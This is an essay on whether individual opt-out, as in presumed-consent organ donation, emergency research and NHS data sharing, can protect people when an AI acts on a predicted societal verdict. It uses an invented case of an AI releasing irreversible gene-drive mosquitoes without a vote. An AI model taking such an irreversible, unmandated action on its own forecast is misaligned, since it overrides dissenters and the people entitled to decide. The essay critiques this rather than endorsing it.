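# Why individual opt-out cannot protect people when an AI acts on a predicted verdict of society

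## What does it mean to act on a predicted verdict?

Consent is permission that one person gives another to do something that would otherwise wrong the giver. A surgeon may operate on a patient who has agreed but not on one who has refused. In a few areas, law and custom let people act without consent because the person concerned would probably have given it. Doctors treat unconscious accident victims on this basis, and some countries' rules on organ donation and emergency research follow similar reasoning.

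These are early cases of acting on a predicted verdict. A verdict is a person's or a society's judgment about whether an option should go ahead. A predicted verdict is a forecast of the verdict people would give if asked, and acting on it means using the forecast instead of asking. In the established cases, the forecaster is a doctor or a legislature, and the action affects one person at a time. An AI could make the same kind of forecast about a whole society and act on it in a matter that nobody there can escape. Whether the established cases support this depends on what made them acceptable.

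### Four kinds of consent

Actual consent is agreement that a person has given, as when someone asks to borrow a neighbour's ladder and the neighbour says yes. Philosophers call this express consent when the person gives it in words, in writing or by raising a hand. Such consent binds only if it meets certain conditions, and the philosopher A. John Simmons lists five in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998). The person has to know the crucial facts, mean to consent, be competent to do so and choose freely. The content of the agreement also has to be acceptable, which is why most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave.

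Tacit consent is actual consent too, given by keeping quiet. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, Simmons (1979) imagined a company chairman who tells the board that next week's compulsory meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks, so the members have agreed to the change and are obliged to attend on Tuesday. Simmons counts silence as consent only if the members know that their consent is at issue, have a reasonable time and a known way to object, and know when that time runs out. Objecting must also be fairly easy and must not harm them badly, as it would if the chairman told objectors to signal by cutting off an arm.

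In *Unintentional Consent*, Edward adds a board member who daydreams through the announcement. He argues, against Simmons, that this member may also have consented, because the member is responsible for not listening. Even then, someone put the question to the people in the room, which nobody does when an AI acts on a forecast.

Presumed consent, which some laws call "deemed consent", is a rule that treats people as agreeing unless they have registered an objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the example of a hospital that tests every incoming patient for HIV except those who ask it not to. The rule applies even to patients who have never heard of the policy, so some bioethicists call presumed consent a fiction. The phrase may mean that the patient has presumably agreed by staying silent, which is hard to believe of someone who did not know there was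 anything to object to. Or it may mean that the patient presumably would have agreed if able to decide. A possible ground for that second claim is that most people would agree and nothing marks this patient as an exception.

The Institute of Medicine's *Organ Donation* (2006) considers using opinion polls as a basis for presuming consent and points out that the presumption would be mistaken for everyone in the minority. It accepts that silence could become valid consent, but only after vigorous public education and with an easy, reliable way to refuse.

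Hypothetical consent is agreement that a person has not given but would give under stated conditions. For example, a passenger has fallen asleep on a train, and at the last stop a stranger touches her gently on the shoulder to wake her. She has not agreed to be touched, but surely she would have. The philosopher David Enoch credits this example to Tom Dougherty in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017). Enoch sets out an obvious difficulty, which is that consent is a power and has no effect until the person who holds it uses it. Similarly, an athlete who would have won under other conditions does not get the medal. Enoch still defends a limited moral role for hypothetical consent.

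The meaning of a predicted verdict depends on the conditions it assumes. It could be what fully rational people would agree to, what real people would have agreed to if pressed for an answer, or what real people would have agreed to had they been able. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simmons accepts only the last as a genuine appeal to consent, giving the example of treating an unconscious casualty. He regards the other two as arguments that an arrangement is best or acceptable, whatever anyone has consented to.

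### From one patient to a million people

Suppose the casualty needs a blood transfusion and the doctor forecasts that she would say yes. Enoch compares her with a second unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist with a strong religious commitment against transfusion, who would benefit equally from surviving. A doctor who reasons from what most patients want will give blood to both and be wrong about the second. The predicted verdict is therefore separate from hypothetical consent. It is someone else's estimate of whether the patient would agree, which is a fact about her. A card in her wallet or a word from a relative can improve the estimate.

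The forecast can also come from software instead of a doctor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the case of patients who refuse a treatment even though reliable algorithms or language models predict that patients like them will be glad to have had it. Acting on this forecast is harder to defend because the patient has refused. The case also shows that a forecast must specify when the patient will approve, since the same person can refuse today and approve next year.

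A forecast of a society's verdict needs a date and a rule, such as simple majority, for combining people's individual verdicts, some of them firm and some barely formed. The forecaster also has to decide who counts, how the question is worded and what people know when they answer it. These choices are mostly trivial for a single patient but can decide the result for a society, and an AI that both forecasts and acts may be making them alone.

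Even a perfect forecast cannot give everyone in a divided population what they would have chosen, as it can for the doctor's single patient. If an AI correctly forecasts that 70% would approve and acts on it, the other 30% get something they would not have approved. Democracies justify overruling such people by appealing to the authority of the majority, but Simmons thinks majorities seem to have authority over us only because we have personally consented to their rule. The doctor also forecasts because the patient cannot answer, whereas the population can. A forecast of the population's answer is therefore only a forecast of what people would have agreed to if pressed, which Simmons does not count as consent.

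This does not mean that every public decision needs everyone's agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that changes to traffic regulations can affect accident rates on a large scale, yet hardly anyone thinks they require each citizen's consent. But a transport ministry ordinarily acts under a law and answers to an elected government. If an AI acted on a predicted verdict, the prediction would have to replace that mandate.

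### The four safeguards

Rules that permit action on a presumption can also limit the harm when the presumption is wrong. Narrow scope limits the kinds of act, person and purpose that the presumption covers. Reversibility means that a decision can be undone without an unbearable burden once people reject it. Exit, or individual opt-out, lets a person exempt themselves from a decision while it goes ahead for others. Independent review is a check by a body that does not depend on the decider and can stop the decision.

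The rule for British doctors includes some of these. The General Medical Council's *Decision making and consent* keeps the scope narrow. It lets a doctor treat an unconscious patient in an emergency when it is impossible to find out the patient's wishes, and only with treatment that is immediately necessary to save life or prevent a serious deterioration. If there is more than one option, the doctor should choose the one that least restricts the patient's rights and freedoms, including future choices, which keeps as much as possible reversible. If the patient regains capacity, the doctor must explain what they did and why, and discuss any further treatment, which the patient can then refuse. A mistaken forecast would still wrong the Christian Scientist gravely, but she could stop the treatment when she woke.

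### An invented example: the mosquito release

In a hypothetical case, an AI runs malaria control for a region of one million people. It can release mosquitoes carrying a gene that spreads through the wild population and that nobody can remove. It predicts that 70% of residents would approve and releases the mosquitoes without a vote. If the prediction is exactly right, 300,000 people live from then on with a change they would not have approved.

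Releasing the new mosquitoes is an indivisible decision, one that affects either everyone in a group or no one, so no member can opt out. Although a resident can refuse a vaccine or leave a bed net unused, she cannot keep the old mosquitoes around her own house while her neighbours get the new ones.

The AI in this story is fictional, but gene drives are real. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to offspring more often than ordinary inheritance allows, so it can become common across a whole population, as Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* explains. One version disables a gene that female mosquitoes need for their development. Females that inherit two broken copies are sterile and cannot bite. When researchers put mosquitoes with this drive into large cages, the populations died out in 245 to 311 days, according to Science News'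 *Who decides whether to use gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes?*. In the wild, the altered genes might well cross borders, and no one could remove them, as The Independent (Uganda) reported in June 2026. Target Malaria, a research consortium that develops the technique, says all studies so far have been confined to laboratories.

The residents who would say yes have strong reasons. Think Global Health cites World Health Organization (WHO) estimates of 282 million malaria cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, with 95% of the burden in Africa. If the mosquitoes work, more people will die for every month spent organising a vote.

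Researchers on real projects do not expect to get each resident's consent either. GeneConvene's *How can decisions be made?*, a guide to the oversight of gene-drive research, reserves individual consent for trials that collect personal information or biological samples. For other activities, researchers need some form of permission from the community, and the WHO recommends that the community choose how to deliberate and give that permission. Ethics committees and government regulators also review the plans. The AI in the example acts on a forecast of the community's permission instead of the permission itself.

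A project can be stopped even after it has been approved. Think Global Health reports that in August 2025 the authorities in Burkina Faso ordered Target Malaria to suspend its activities after a small release of mosquitoes without a gene drive, even though the project had biosafety, environmental and local community approvals. If the mosquitoes had carried a gene drive that was already spreading, the order would have come too late to recall the genes.

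### The argument in four steps

The argument against resting the AI's release on the older practices runs as follows.

1. People have accepted action on predicted consent where safeguards limited the harm of error. A counterexample would be an established practice that presumes consent with none of the four safeguards, and that the people under it knowingly accept. The claim would also fail if the safeguards turned out to be incidental. Opt-out organ donation, for instance, may owe its appeal mainly to the huge benefit for the recipient and the far smaller harm to the dead donor, a possibility that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises.

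2. Nobody can leave an indivisible decision. This is true by definition, so any dispute has to be about whether a particular decision is indivisible. For the mosquitoes, an opponent would have to show that the release could spare a village that refused it, or that residents could move out of its reach at a price they could bear.

3. Narrow scope, reversibility and independent review weaken when a decision covers a whole society. Here the evidence could go either way, and it may differ from one safeguard to the next. A second genetic change that reliably undid the first would restore reversibility. So far as review goes, the claim would fail if a board had the expertise to judge the AI's forecast, did not depend on the AI for its information, and could halt the release in time.

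4. So the precedents do not by themselves license the AI's act. Someone could grant everything above and still resist this conclusion, by arguing that the precedents drew their force from the accuracy of the forecast all along and that the safeguards only made up for poor forecasting. A sufficiently accurate AI could then do without them. The conclusion is also narrower than a verdict against the release. A statute, a vote or the community's own procedure might justify it, and so might the number of lives at stake, but each of those would be a different justification from the one that covers the unconscious patient.

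## What protects people whose consent is presumed?

Opt-out organ donation and emergency medical research are the two main cases in which the law lets others act on consent that a person has not given. Opt-out donation laws give adults years to refuse, and many countries also let the family object after a death. The American rule on emergency research gives patients almost no chance to refuse beforehand and relies instead on strict conditions and outside review. If safeguards are what make presumed consent acceptable, they have to work in practice.

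### Who the organ donation laws cover

Under an opt-out law, adults who die without recording a decision count as willing organ donors. Wales introduced the UK's first such system in December 2015. England followed in May 2020 and Scotland in March 2021, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Opt out legislation reports*. Ireland's system started on 17 June 2025 under the Human Tissue Act 2024.

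In Wales and England, a person can register as an organ donor, register a refusal, tell relatives or friends what they want, appoint someone else to decide, or do nothing. The law presumes consent only for those who do nothing. Scotland's law is much the same but uses the term "deemed authorisation".

*Presumed dissent* (Williams, O'Donovan and Wilkinson, 2022) reports that governments in all four parts of the UK gave two reasons for switching to opt-out organ donation. They wanted more organs and a system that matched people's wishes more closely. In England, about 80% of people supported organ donation but only 39% had signed the donor register, and supporters of the change blamed the gap on procrastination. The second reason rests on a predicted verdict, because officials inferred from polls of the whole population that most people who had stayed silent would say yes.

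This inference is weaker than it looks, because many of the most willing people have already registered and the presumption applies only to the rest. In March 2025, 39.6% of England's population were registered donors and 4.0% were registered objectors, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Opt Out Legislation Summary Report* (2025). The other 56.4% had done neither. If 80% of the population support donation, about 72% of this unregistered group do. But Williams and colleagues also report that 65% of people are willing to donate after death, and on that figure only about 45% of the unregistered group would agree. The arithmetic is crude, since it combines figures from different years and the register percentages count children in the population. Still, whether the presumption appears right for most of the people it covers could depend on which poll question officials choose.

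Under these laws, deemed consent does not apply to children (under 18 in England and Wales, under 16 in Scotland), to adults who had lacked the capacity to understand it for a significant period before they died, or to anyone who had lived in the country for less than 12 months. Someone, usually a relative, has to give explicit consent for people in these groups. Williams and colleagues argue that it would be wrong to presume consent from the inaction of people who cannot consent, or who cannot reasonably be expected to know how to refuse.

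Some long-standing residents did not know how to refuse either. England's law took effect in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when planned publicity campaigns did not go ahead, and many people never learned of the change. *Process evaluation of specialist nurse implementation* (Noyes, Mclaughlin and colleagues, 2019) also found gaps in the Welsh media campaign. Simmons would not count such silence as consent, because he requires people to know that their consent is at issue. A 12-month residence rule is easy to check, but it cannot identify lifelong residents who never heard of the change.

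### Organs that need explicit consent

The British laws also limit which organs the presumption covers. It applies to common transplants, including hearts, lungs, livers, corneas, skin and bone. Doctors who want to transplant a rarer part, such as the face or the reproductive organs, need explicit consent from the donor, a representative the donor nominated or a close relative. Williams and colleagues call this "presumed dissent" because the law treats silence about these organs as refusal.

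People who support organ donation in general may not be willing to donate every part of their body. In a 2019 American survey that Williams and colleagues cite, 90.4% of respondents supported organ donation, but only 64% would donate their hands and 46.9% their face. An official who used the general figure to presume consent to face donation would be wrong about more than half of the respondents.

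Other people have no view. Someone who has never heard of a uterus transplant has probably not decided whether to donate her uterus, so a forecaster has no existing preference to find. Williams and colleagues suggest that it may be unreasonable to deem that she has consented, but they leave open whether some other argument could justify taking the organ.

A narrow scope may also stop worried people from leaving the system altogether. When the English government consulted the public in 2017, 15% of the 16,730 people who answered the relevant question said they would opt out if the law changed, though people who respond to consultations are not a random sample. In Brazil, many people rushed to register as non-donors after an opt-out law took effect, because they feared that doctors would remove their organs before they were dead. The country repealed the law after a year. In France in the early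 1990s, doctors removed a dead teenager's eyes without his parents' explicit agreement, as the law allowed. The parents filed a complaint, and cornea donations fell from 3,774 in 1991 to 2,383 in 1993. Donations took more than four years to recover.

British lawmakers, however, chose which transplants the presumption covers by how common they are, which is a poor guide to how willing people are to donate. When British families agreed to donation in 2019–20, they refused kidneys in only 0.25% of cases, but skin in 40%, bone in 43% and corneas in 51%, and the presumption covers all four. Relatives may be more reluctant than donors, since only about 10% of people on the donor register exclude their corneas. Even so, Williams and colleagues want policymakers to find out what people think about each organ before deciding what to include. Under that approach, corneas would need much closer scrutiny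 than kidneys.

### The register and the family

While she is alive, a person can register a refusal, withdraw it or register as a donor instead, but no one can reverse the removal of her organs. If a relative finds her signed refusal after surgeons have taken her heart, it is too late to act on it. Opt-out donation therefore depends heavily on people refusing in time and on hospitals finding out that they have.

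The right to refuse organ donation works well for those who use it. In 2024/25, NHS Blood and Transplant counted 316 conversations with the families of potential donors who had refused on the register, in writing or aloud, and none ended in consent to donation. By March 2025, about 2.7 million people in the UK, or 3.9% of the population, had registered an objection. The share was highest in Wales, at 5.8%.

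But people who refuse often do not use the register. Noyes and colleagues followed all 205 cases in which staff approached a family about donation in the first 18 months of the Welsh law. In 34 cases the dead person had refused, 26 of them only verbally. Hospitals presumably learned of most of these verbal refusals from relatives. If nobody had asked the families, doctors might have treated those 26 people as willing donors despite their stated wishes.

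Countries differ in how much power they give relatives over donation. In a "hard" opt-out system, such as Austria's or Singapore's, the law gives them none, so a person who does not want to donate is protected only if they have objected in a way the law recognizes. In a "soft" system, relatives have a say and sometimes the final decision. A hard system should produce more organs, since relatives cannot block donation, but Williams and colleagues point out that it might frighten more people into opting out.

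Formally, relatives have a fairly modest role in the British version. They are witnesses to what the dead person wanted, and a specialist nurse asks whether they know anything that would lead a reasonable person to conclude that the dead person would not have agreed. The Welsh reformers hoped that relatives would put their own views aside. In practice, relatives can stop a donation for any reason. Clinicians in Wales acknowledged to Noyes and colleagues that they would not go ahead if the family refused. McLaughlin (2024), in *Evaluation of the Organ Donation Act*, calls the English law "soft" for the same reason. Ireland also leaves the final decision to the family.

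British hospitals do not go ahead with a donation based on deemed consent if they cannot find any family to consult. The Human Tissue Authority, which regulates the use of human organs and tissue, judged that the risk to public confidence would outweigh the benefits. The health minister Zubir Ahmed confirmed in *Organs* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, that this was still the position in April 2026. Hospitals therefore rely on a person's silence only when someone who may be able to correct the presumption is available.

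Relatives are also the nearest thing to independent reviewers, since no ethics committee rules on individual donations. The specialist nurses must make sure consent is lawful, but they work for NHS Blood and Transplant, which is trying to increase the number of donors. Noyes and colleagues found that these nurses were under more pressure to raise donation than anyone else involved in the Welsh reform. A family does not depend on the donation service and can stop the operation.

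Families are flawed reviewers, though, because they have to answer soon after a death that is often sudden, and they may be expressing their own wishes. In 2025/26, 167 British families overruled a relative who had registered as a donor or had told them of a wish to donate, according to NHS Blood and Transplant (2026). Family vetoes correct some mistaken presumptions of consent but also override some correct ones, and nobody can be sure which has happened when the dead person left no record.

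### What happened after countries switched

In Wales, families consented to organ donation in 45.8% of cases in 2014/15, the last full year before the soft opt-out law, and in 61.0% (125 of 205) during the law's first 18 months. Noyes and colleagues do not credit the rise to the law alone, because the earlier figure was an unusual dip and consent also rose in the rest of the UK, from 58.6% to 63.1%, while the other nations still had opt-in systems. The Welsh rate reached 69.1% in 2020/21 but fell back to 57.2% by 2024/25. *Short-term impact of introducing a soft opt-out organ donation system in Wales* (2019) reports that people did not opt out in large numbers, as some had feared they would.

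Comparisons between countries used to look more favourable to opt-out. Williams and colleagues cite a 2008 review of five studies from Austria, Belgium and Singapore. All five studies found more donation after the switch to opt-out. But countries often improved their transplant services at the same time, so it is hard to tell what the law contributed.

Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, tried to separate the two by comparing yearly donor numbers before and after the switch in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. They had started with 39 countries but excluded the rest, mostly because those had too little data from before their laws changed. Their statistical model accounted for each country's starting level, its trend over time and the pandemic. The odds that a person became a donor rose by about 2.7% a year regardless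 of the law. The switch to opt-out was associated with a further change of −1.67%, with a plausible range from a fall of about 6.6% to a rise of about 3.5%. The data favoured a model in which the switch had no effect by roughly 160 to 1. The researchers also found no sign that donations grew faster in the years after a switch.

Five countries are not many, and the study excludes England because its law was too recent. But *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* reports a similar result from comparing countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 with countries that kept opt-in. Deceased donation rose slightly after a switch, though the increase could easily be due to chance.

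One reason for these weak results may be that relatives seem to give far more weight to a person's actual decision than to a legal presumption about it. In England in 2024/25, staff spoke to the families of 872 people whom the law deemed to have consented. NHS Blood and Transplant reports that 46.3% of these families supported donation, compared with 86.6% when the dead person had actively said yes. Across the UK, support in deemed-consent cases was 48.2% that year and about 45% in 2025/26, when 602 of 1,092 families did not support donation.

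This weakens organ donation as a precedent for acting on a forecast. British hospitals presume that someone who recorded no decision would agree to donate, then consult the family, and more than half of families say no. The relatives may be guessing too, and many of the dead may have wanted to donate. *International experts advise on action to support more families to say yes* (2026), from NHS Blood and Transplant, describes an expert report that still credits the deemed-consent laws with positive effects. But even if relatives often guess wrong, the British public has accepted presumed consent with a last-minute family veto. Austria and Singapore come closer to acting on the presumption alone, so people there depend much more on opting out themselves.

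### The American rule for emergency research

Researchers who want to improve emergency care have to study patients who often can't consent. Suppose an American hospital wants to test a new drug on people who arrive bleeding heavily after road accidents. All of them will get the usual care, and half will also get the drug while the other half get a placebo. The patients are unconscious, and the drug helps only if doctors give it within an hour.

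Researchers ordinarily need informed consent from each patient or from someone with legal authority to decide for them. Since 1996, section 50.24 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, has allowed an exception under a long list of conditions. An institutional review board, the ethics committee that approves research on people, must find that the trial meets every condition and document its reasons. A licensed doctor who is on the board or advising it, and who is not otherwise taking part in the trial, must agree.

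The board must first find that the patients are in a life-threatening situation for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and that the trial is necessary to find out whether the new treatment is safe and effective. It must also find that the researchers could not practicably run the trial without the exception.

Consent must be unfeasible for three reasons at once: the patients' medical condition prevents them from consenting, treatment has to begin before a legal representative could consent for them, and there is no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance. Road accident victims meet all three conditions, but people with a known heart defect might not, because their doctors could ask them about the trial at an earlier appointment.

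Taking part must also offer each patient the prospect of direct benefit. Animal studies and other evidence must suggest that the treatment could help, and its risks must be reasonable given the patient's condition and what is known about standard care. The rule explicitly allows placebo-controlled trials, however, so half the accident victims would enter the study without getting the drug.

Before the trial begins, the researchers or the board must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and where the patients will come from. The researchers must also publicly disclose the plan, its risks and its expected benefits to those communities, and publish the results afterwards. Residents can comment during the consultation, but the rule gives them no power to refuse on the community's behalf, which they would have under the community authorisation used for some area-wide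 releases.

An independent data monitoring committee oversees the trial while it runs. The sponsor, usually the company or institution behind the trial, must also submit a separate application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that regulates medicines. If a review board rejects the trial, it must give its reasons in writing, and the sponsor must pass them to the FDA and to any other board considering a substantially equivalent trial. This makes it harder to take a rejected plan to a more lenient board without mentioning the rejection.

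When a patient arrives, the researchers must try to reach a legal representative while the treatment could still work and, if feasible, ask for consent. If no representative is reasonably available, they must try to reach another family member and ask whether that person objects. The researchers can proceed without this relative's agreement, as long as he or she does not object. If they reach nobody in time, they can enrol the patient anyway.

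Afterwards, the researchers must tell the patient about the trial as soon as feasible, or tell a representative or relative if the patient is still incapacitated. The patient can then leave at any time without penalty or loss of benefits. A patient who wakes and objects can refuse further doses and follow-up visits, but cannot undo the dose already given. If the patient dies before the researchers reach anyone, they must inform the family if feasible.

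The rule allows researchers to keep a register of people who refuse in advance, but does not require one. A resident who reads the public notice and does not want to take part therefore has no guaranteed way to stay out of the trial. If she later has an accident and arrives at the hospital unconscious and alone, researchers may enroll her.

### How the emergency safeguards work in practice

The limits on scope have stopped some research. In Relias Media's *Ethics of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Research*, Roger Lewis, a professor of emergency medicine, gives the example of an injury that 80% of patients survive with current treatment. Researchers who hope to raise survival to 90% may not qualify for the exception, because it is unclear whether the existing treatment counts as unsatisfactory. The FDA has sometimes refused the exception because most patients already do well,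 even though there was considerable room for improvement.

The evidence on community consultation is less reassuring. Klein, Moore and Biros reviewed 28 published studies that had enrolled patients without prior consent. According to Relias Media, only 46% mentioned community consultation and 36% mentioned public disclosure. Half reported an FDA application, and 46% explained why they needed to do without consent. The researchers may have taken the missing steps and described them only in their submissions to the review board, but readers of more than half of these studies could not tell whether anyone had consulted the community.

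Even when researchers consult the community, they may reach very few people. Terri Schmidt, an emergency researcher and ethicist, attended a community meeting for the first study of this kind at Oregon Health & Science University. Four people came, despite the organisers' efforts. The head of the review board still planned to approve the study, but said the university needed better ways to involve the community. That decision may have been right, but the opinions of four people are poor evidence that a city would agree to the study.

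Patients' later views would be a more direct test of the presumption. In the same article, Lewis observes that relatively few people enrolled in this way withdraw or are dissatisfied, and he argues that regulators should consider widening the exception. The observation is encouraging, but he gives no figures. It also leaves out patients who died or never recovered enough to answer, and there may be many of them in trials of cardiac arrest or severe brain injury. Survivors may judge the trial by how well they recovered. A patient who stays in a trial after a single injection has little left to withdraw from, so a low withdrawal rate may not mean that patients would have agreed beforehand.

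Lewis's proposal also shows why a narrow scope may be hard to keep narrow. If few people complain about a practice in the most desperate cases, researchers can cite the lack of complaints as a reason to extend it to less desperate ones. That may be a good reason, since better treatments save lives. But if an experimental drug turns out to be harmful, patients with an 80% chance of surviving have more to lose than patients who would almost certainly die without it.

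### Does presumed consent need a right to opt out first?

Since 1996, American law has allowed some emergency research without consent, and it does not guarantee anyone the right to refuse beforehand. It protects patients mainly by limiting the research and requiring review by people who can stop it. This counts against the view that presumed consent is acceptable only if people can opt out in advance. A defender of acting on predicted verdicts could reasonably ask why an AI should have to let everyone opt out when hospitals do not have to.

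One answer is that emergency patients can still opt out to some extent. A representative can refuse for them, a relative can object, and the patient can withdraw on waking. This is possible because researchers enrol patients one at a time and can leave one out while treating the next. The rule is therefore evidence that a late and partial opt-out can sometimes be enough, but it is weaker evidence about a decision that no one can opt out of at any stage.

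The American exception also applies only when researchers cannot ask for consent. The AI in the mosquito example could ask the residents, so to rely on this precedent it would have to show that the delay caused by asking was too dangerous.

It is also unclear how far the public has accepted emergency research without consent. Legislators and regulators have accepted it, and few enrolled patients seem to complain, but many people may never have heard of the rule. Opt-out donation has had more public debate, and millions of people have registered a decision under it. Emergency research therefore shows that a legal system can work without guaranteeing people a chance to opt out beforehand, but not whether people would accept this if they knew about it.

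The table compares the British opt-out laws with the American rule on emergency research.

| Safeguard | Opt-out organ donation in Britain | Emergency research in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Covers common transplants from adults who had capacity and had lived in the country for at least 12 months | Covers life-threatening conditions without satisfactory treatment, where patients cannot consent and may benefit directly |
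| Reversibility | People can change their registered choice until they die; nobody can reverse the removal of organs | Patients can leave the trial later but cannot undo treatment they have already had |
| Exit before the act | Strong for people who know about the law: they can register a refusal or tell their family | Weak: the rule requires no advance register of refusals |
| Role of relatives | Can stop the donation in practice, even against the dead person's recorded wish | A representative can consent or refuse, and another relative can object, if researchers reach them in time |
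| Independent review | Weak in individual cases, where the family is the main outside check | Strong on paper: an ethics board, an independent data monitoring committee and the FDA |
| Evidence from practice | Families supported 46.3% of deemed-consent cases in England in 2024/25 | 46% of 28 published studies mentioned community consultation |

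## What does a right to opt out do, and when is it impossible?

People usually defend a right to opt out because it protects whoever uses it. A Welsh woman who refuses to be an organ donor keeps her organs, whatever the law presumes about her neighbours. Refusals also matter to people who never refuse. Officials who presume that most silent people would agree can check that against the number of refusals, and would have to abandon the presumption if half the country refused. Refusals also deprive the decision-maker of something, in this case donors, and so give lawmakers a reason to change a rule that many people dislike, as Brazil's lawmakers did after a rush of refusals.

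Opting out therefore spares the dissenter, shows whether the presumption was right, and puts pressure on the decider. It can do some of these without the others. When England tried to collect family doctors' records in 2021, the opt-outs may have spared few of the people who used them, but they helped to stop the plan.

### The mass opt-outs in England

Nearly everyone in England is registered with a general practitioner (GP), a family doctor who holds their lifelong medical record. On 12 May 2021 the government launched General Practice Data for Planning and Research, a plan to copy the coded parts of these records into a central database for researchers and health planners. The database would disguise patients' identities and include everyone who had not opted out. The first upload was due on 1 July.

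Few people objected until the national press covered the story. Computer Weekly's *Over a million opt out of NHS data-sharing* gives official figures of 107,249 opt-outs in May and 1,275,153 in June. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, used slightly different dates and counted 1,339,862 between the end of May and the end of June. They found that the share of registered patients who had opted out rose from 2.77% to 4.97% in that month and reached 5.39% by November.

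The government first postponed the upload to September and then, on 19 July, dropped the start date. *GP Data for Planning and Research* (Churchill, 2021), a minister's letter to every GP in England, set four conditions for going ahead. The health service had to be able to delete the data of patients who opted out after an upload, clear the backlog of opt-outs, build a secure system where researchers could work without taking copies away, and make more patients aware of the scheme. The deletion condition addressed a complaint from campaigners at medConfidential, who had warned patients in *Collecting GP data* (2021) that a late opt-out would stop further sharing but would not erase the history already taken.

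The collection has still not begun, as far as official accounts show. NHS Digital's programme page *General Practice Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR)*, last edited in February 2026, describes it as under development.

Ministers were under pressure from the opt-outs and from doctors and technology experts who had criticised the plan. The opt-outs also caused problems directly. Andrew Thorne-Marsh, who managed the programme, recalls that it "quickly ground to a halt". His *What we discovered when designing an opt-out service* describes surgeries struggling with paper forms, and gaps in the data that planners already relied on.

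Many of the people who opted out may not have protected their GP records. Patients had two ways to object. A "Type 1" opt-out, made on a paper form at the surgery, kept the record from leaving the practice for anything but the patient's own care. A national data opt-out stopped the health service from sharing identifiable data for research and planning. The 1.3 million were national opt-outs, which according to medConfidential would not have stopped any GP records from being extracted. Some of these people presumably registered a Type 1 opt-out as well. The national opt-outs still helped to halt the upload for 60 million patients.

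Most people who objected during the June surge had probably been silent in May because they had not heard of the plan. The plan was much the same in late June as in mid-May, and the main change was that more people knew about it. An AI that checked its forecast against the opt-out figures for May would have seen that fewer than 3% of patients had objected, and would have found no sign of a mistake.

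For the same reason, nobody can conclude that the 95% who never opted out agreed, and the number of opt-outs is closer to a minimum for how many people object than to a count of them. Public research for the programme in 2022 found that people knew they could opt out but understood little about the different ways to do it. A third of surgery staff did not know what a Type 1 opt-out was. Almost 75% of those surveyed thought their data should help the health service to improve. About a quarter did not say so, which is roughly five times the share who had opted out. Support also fell sharply when people were asked about organisations outside the health service.

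Opt-out rates show where dissent is concentrated, which a single national forecast would hide. Tazare and colleagues found that at the end of June 2021 the rate was 11.35% in Oldham and 2.31% in Doncaster, with no clear link between an area's rate and how poor it was. The rates don't show why people object, and sometimes people object to the decider. Stanciuc reported in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients* (2026) that a minister told MPs distrust of Palantir, an American data company, was behind a rise of about 60,000 opt-outs in four months. A forecast that people approve of medical research could be right even if many of them reject the organisation that handles the data.

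### How much protection does exit give in practice?

In *Disconsents*, the American law professors Levinson and Pozen (2026) doubt that people have much real power to refuse. They argue that US law has come to rely on consent in more and more areas over the past fifty years, while the conditions that give consent its value have decayed. They say a person's agreement counts for less when someone has pressured her, she has no good alternative, or she does not understand what she is agreeing to.

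Their clearest example is online privacy. A company posts a long notice about what it does with data, and anyone who uses the service counts as having accepted it. Levinson and Pozen cite an experiment in which 98% of people who signed up for a fictitious social network failed to notice that its terms required them to hand over their firstborn child. The idea that customers who do notice what the terms say can opt out "rings increasingly hollow" when people need the big platforms for work, shopping and friendship.

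Medical opt-outs have similar faults. The Markup's *Patients* (2026), a guide for Americans who want to keep their records private, reports that medical providers often tell patients they can opt out but don't explain how. In England, a backlog of paper forms left people wondering whether anyone had recorded their choice.

If opting out protects so few people, an AI that acts where no one can opt out may be taking little away from them, so it is fair to compare its act with opt-outs as they actually work. But a bad opt-out can be improved. Officials can replace the paper form with a website, and Thorne-Marsh's team built and tested a prototype. Levinson and Pozen expect such reforms to fail on their own because they leave imbalances of power and information in place, but a government could try to change those too. When the AI's act replaces the local mosquitoes, no such reform would let a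 resident keep the old ones.

The English case also suggests that opting out can put strong pressure on a plan even when it protects people poorly. About one patient in twenty had opted out, often using a version that would not have worked, and the plan stopped. Levinson and Pozen's criticism applies most strongly to treating people who have not opted out as having agreed. An AI would make that mistake if it counted the absence of objections as support for its forecast.

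### Decisions that nobody can leave

Even when a patient can opt out of data collection, decisions based on other people's data still affect her care. Tazare and colleagues show how opt-outs can affect studies that use the remaining records. They imagine a study of 10 million adults with an 80% chance of detecting a small rise in a rare cancer. If 5% of people opt out at random, the chance falls to 78%, and if 20% do, it falls to 71%. Opt-outs that are not random can do more harm. If people with anxiety and people with the cancer are both especially likely to opt out, the remaining records can show a link between the two conditions that does not exist. A health service that acts on this false link will apply it to all its patients, including those who withdrew their records.

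Whether a decision is indivisible can depend on the size of the area to be exempted. A city cannot fluoridate the water of one flat and not the flat next door, but it can leave out a district with its own water supply. If a gene drive spreads across a region, even a district cannot be exempted.

In the mosquito example, 300,000 of the million residents disapprove. If the AI could exempt individuals and two thirds of these dissenters opted out, the other 100,000 would still live with a change they would have rejected. Perhaps they never heard of the scheme or could not manage the form. Since the AI cannot exempt anyone, all 300,000 are affected.

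The right to opt out also limits the damage from a bad forecast. If real approval were 50% instead of the predicted 70%, there would be 500,000 dissenters. If they opted out at the same rate, about 167,000 would remain, some 67,000 more than if the forecast had been right. If nobody could leave, the same error would add 200,000 people, three times as many, and there would be no departures to reveal it.

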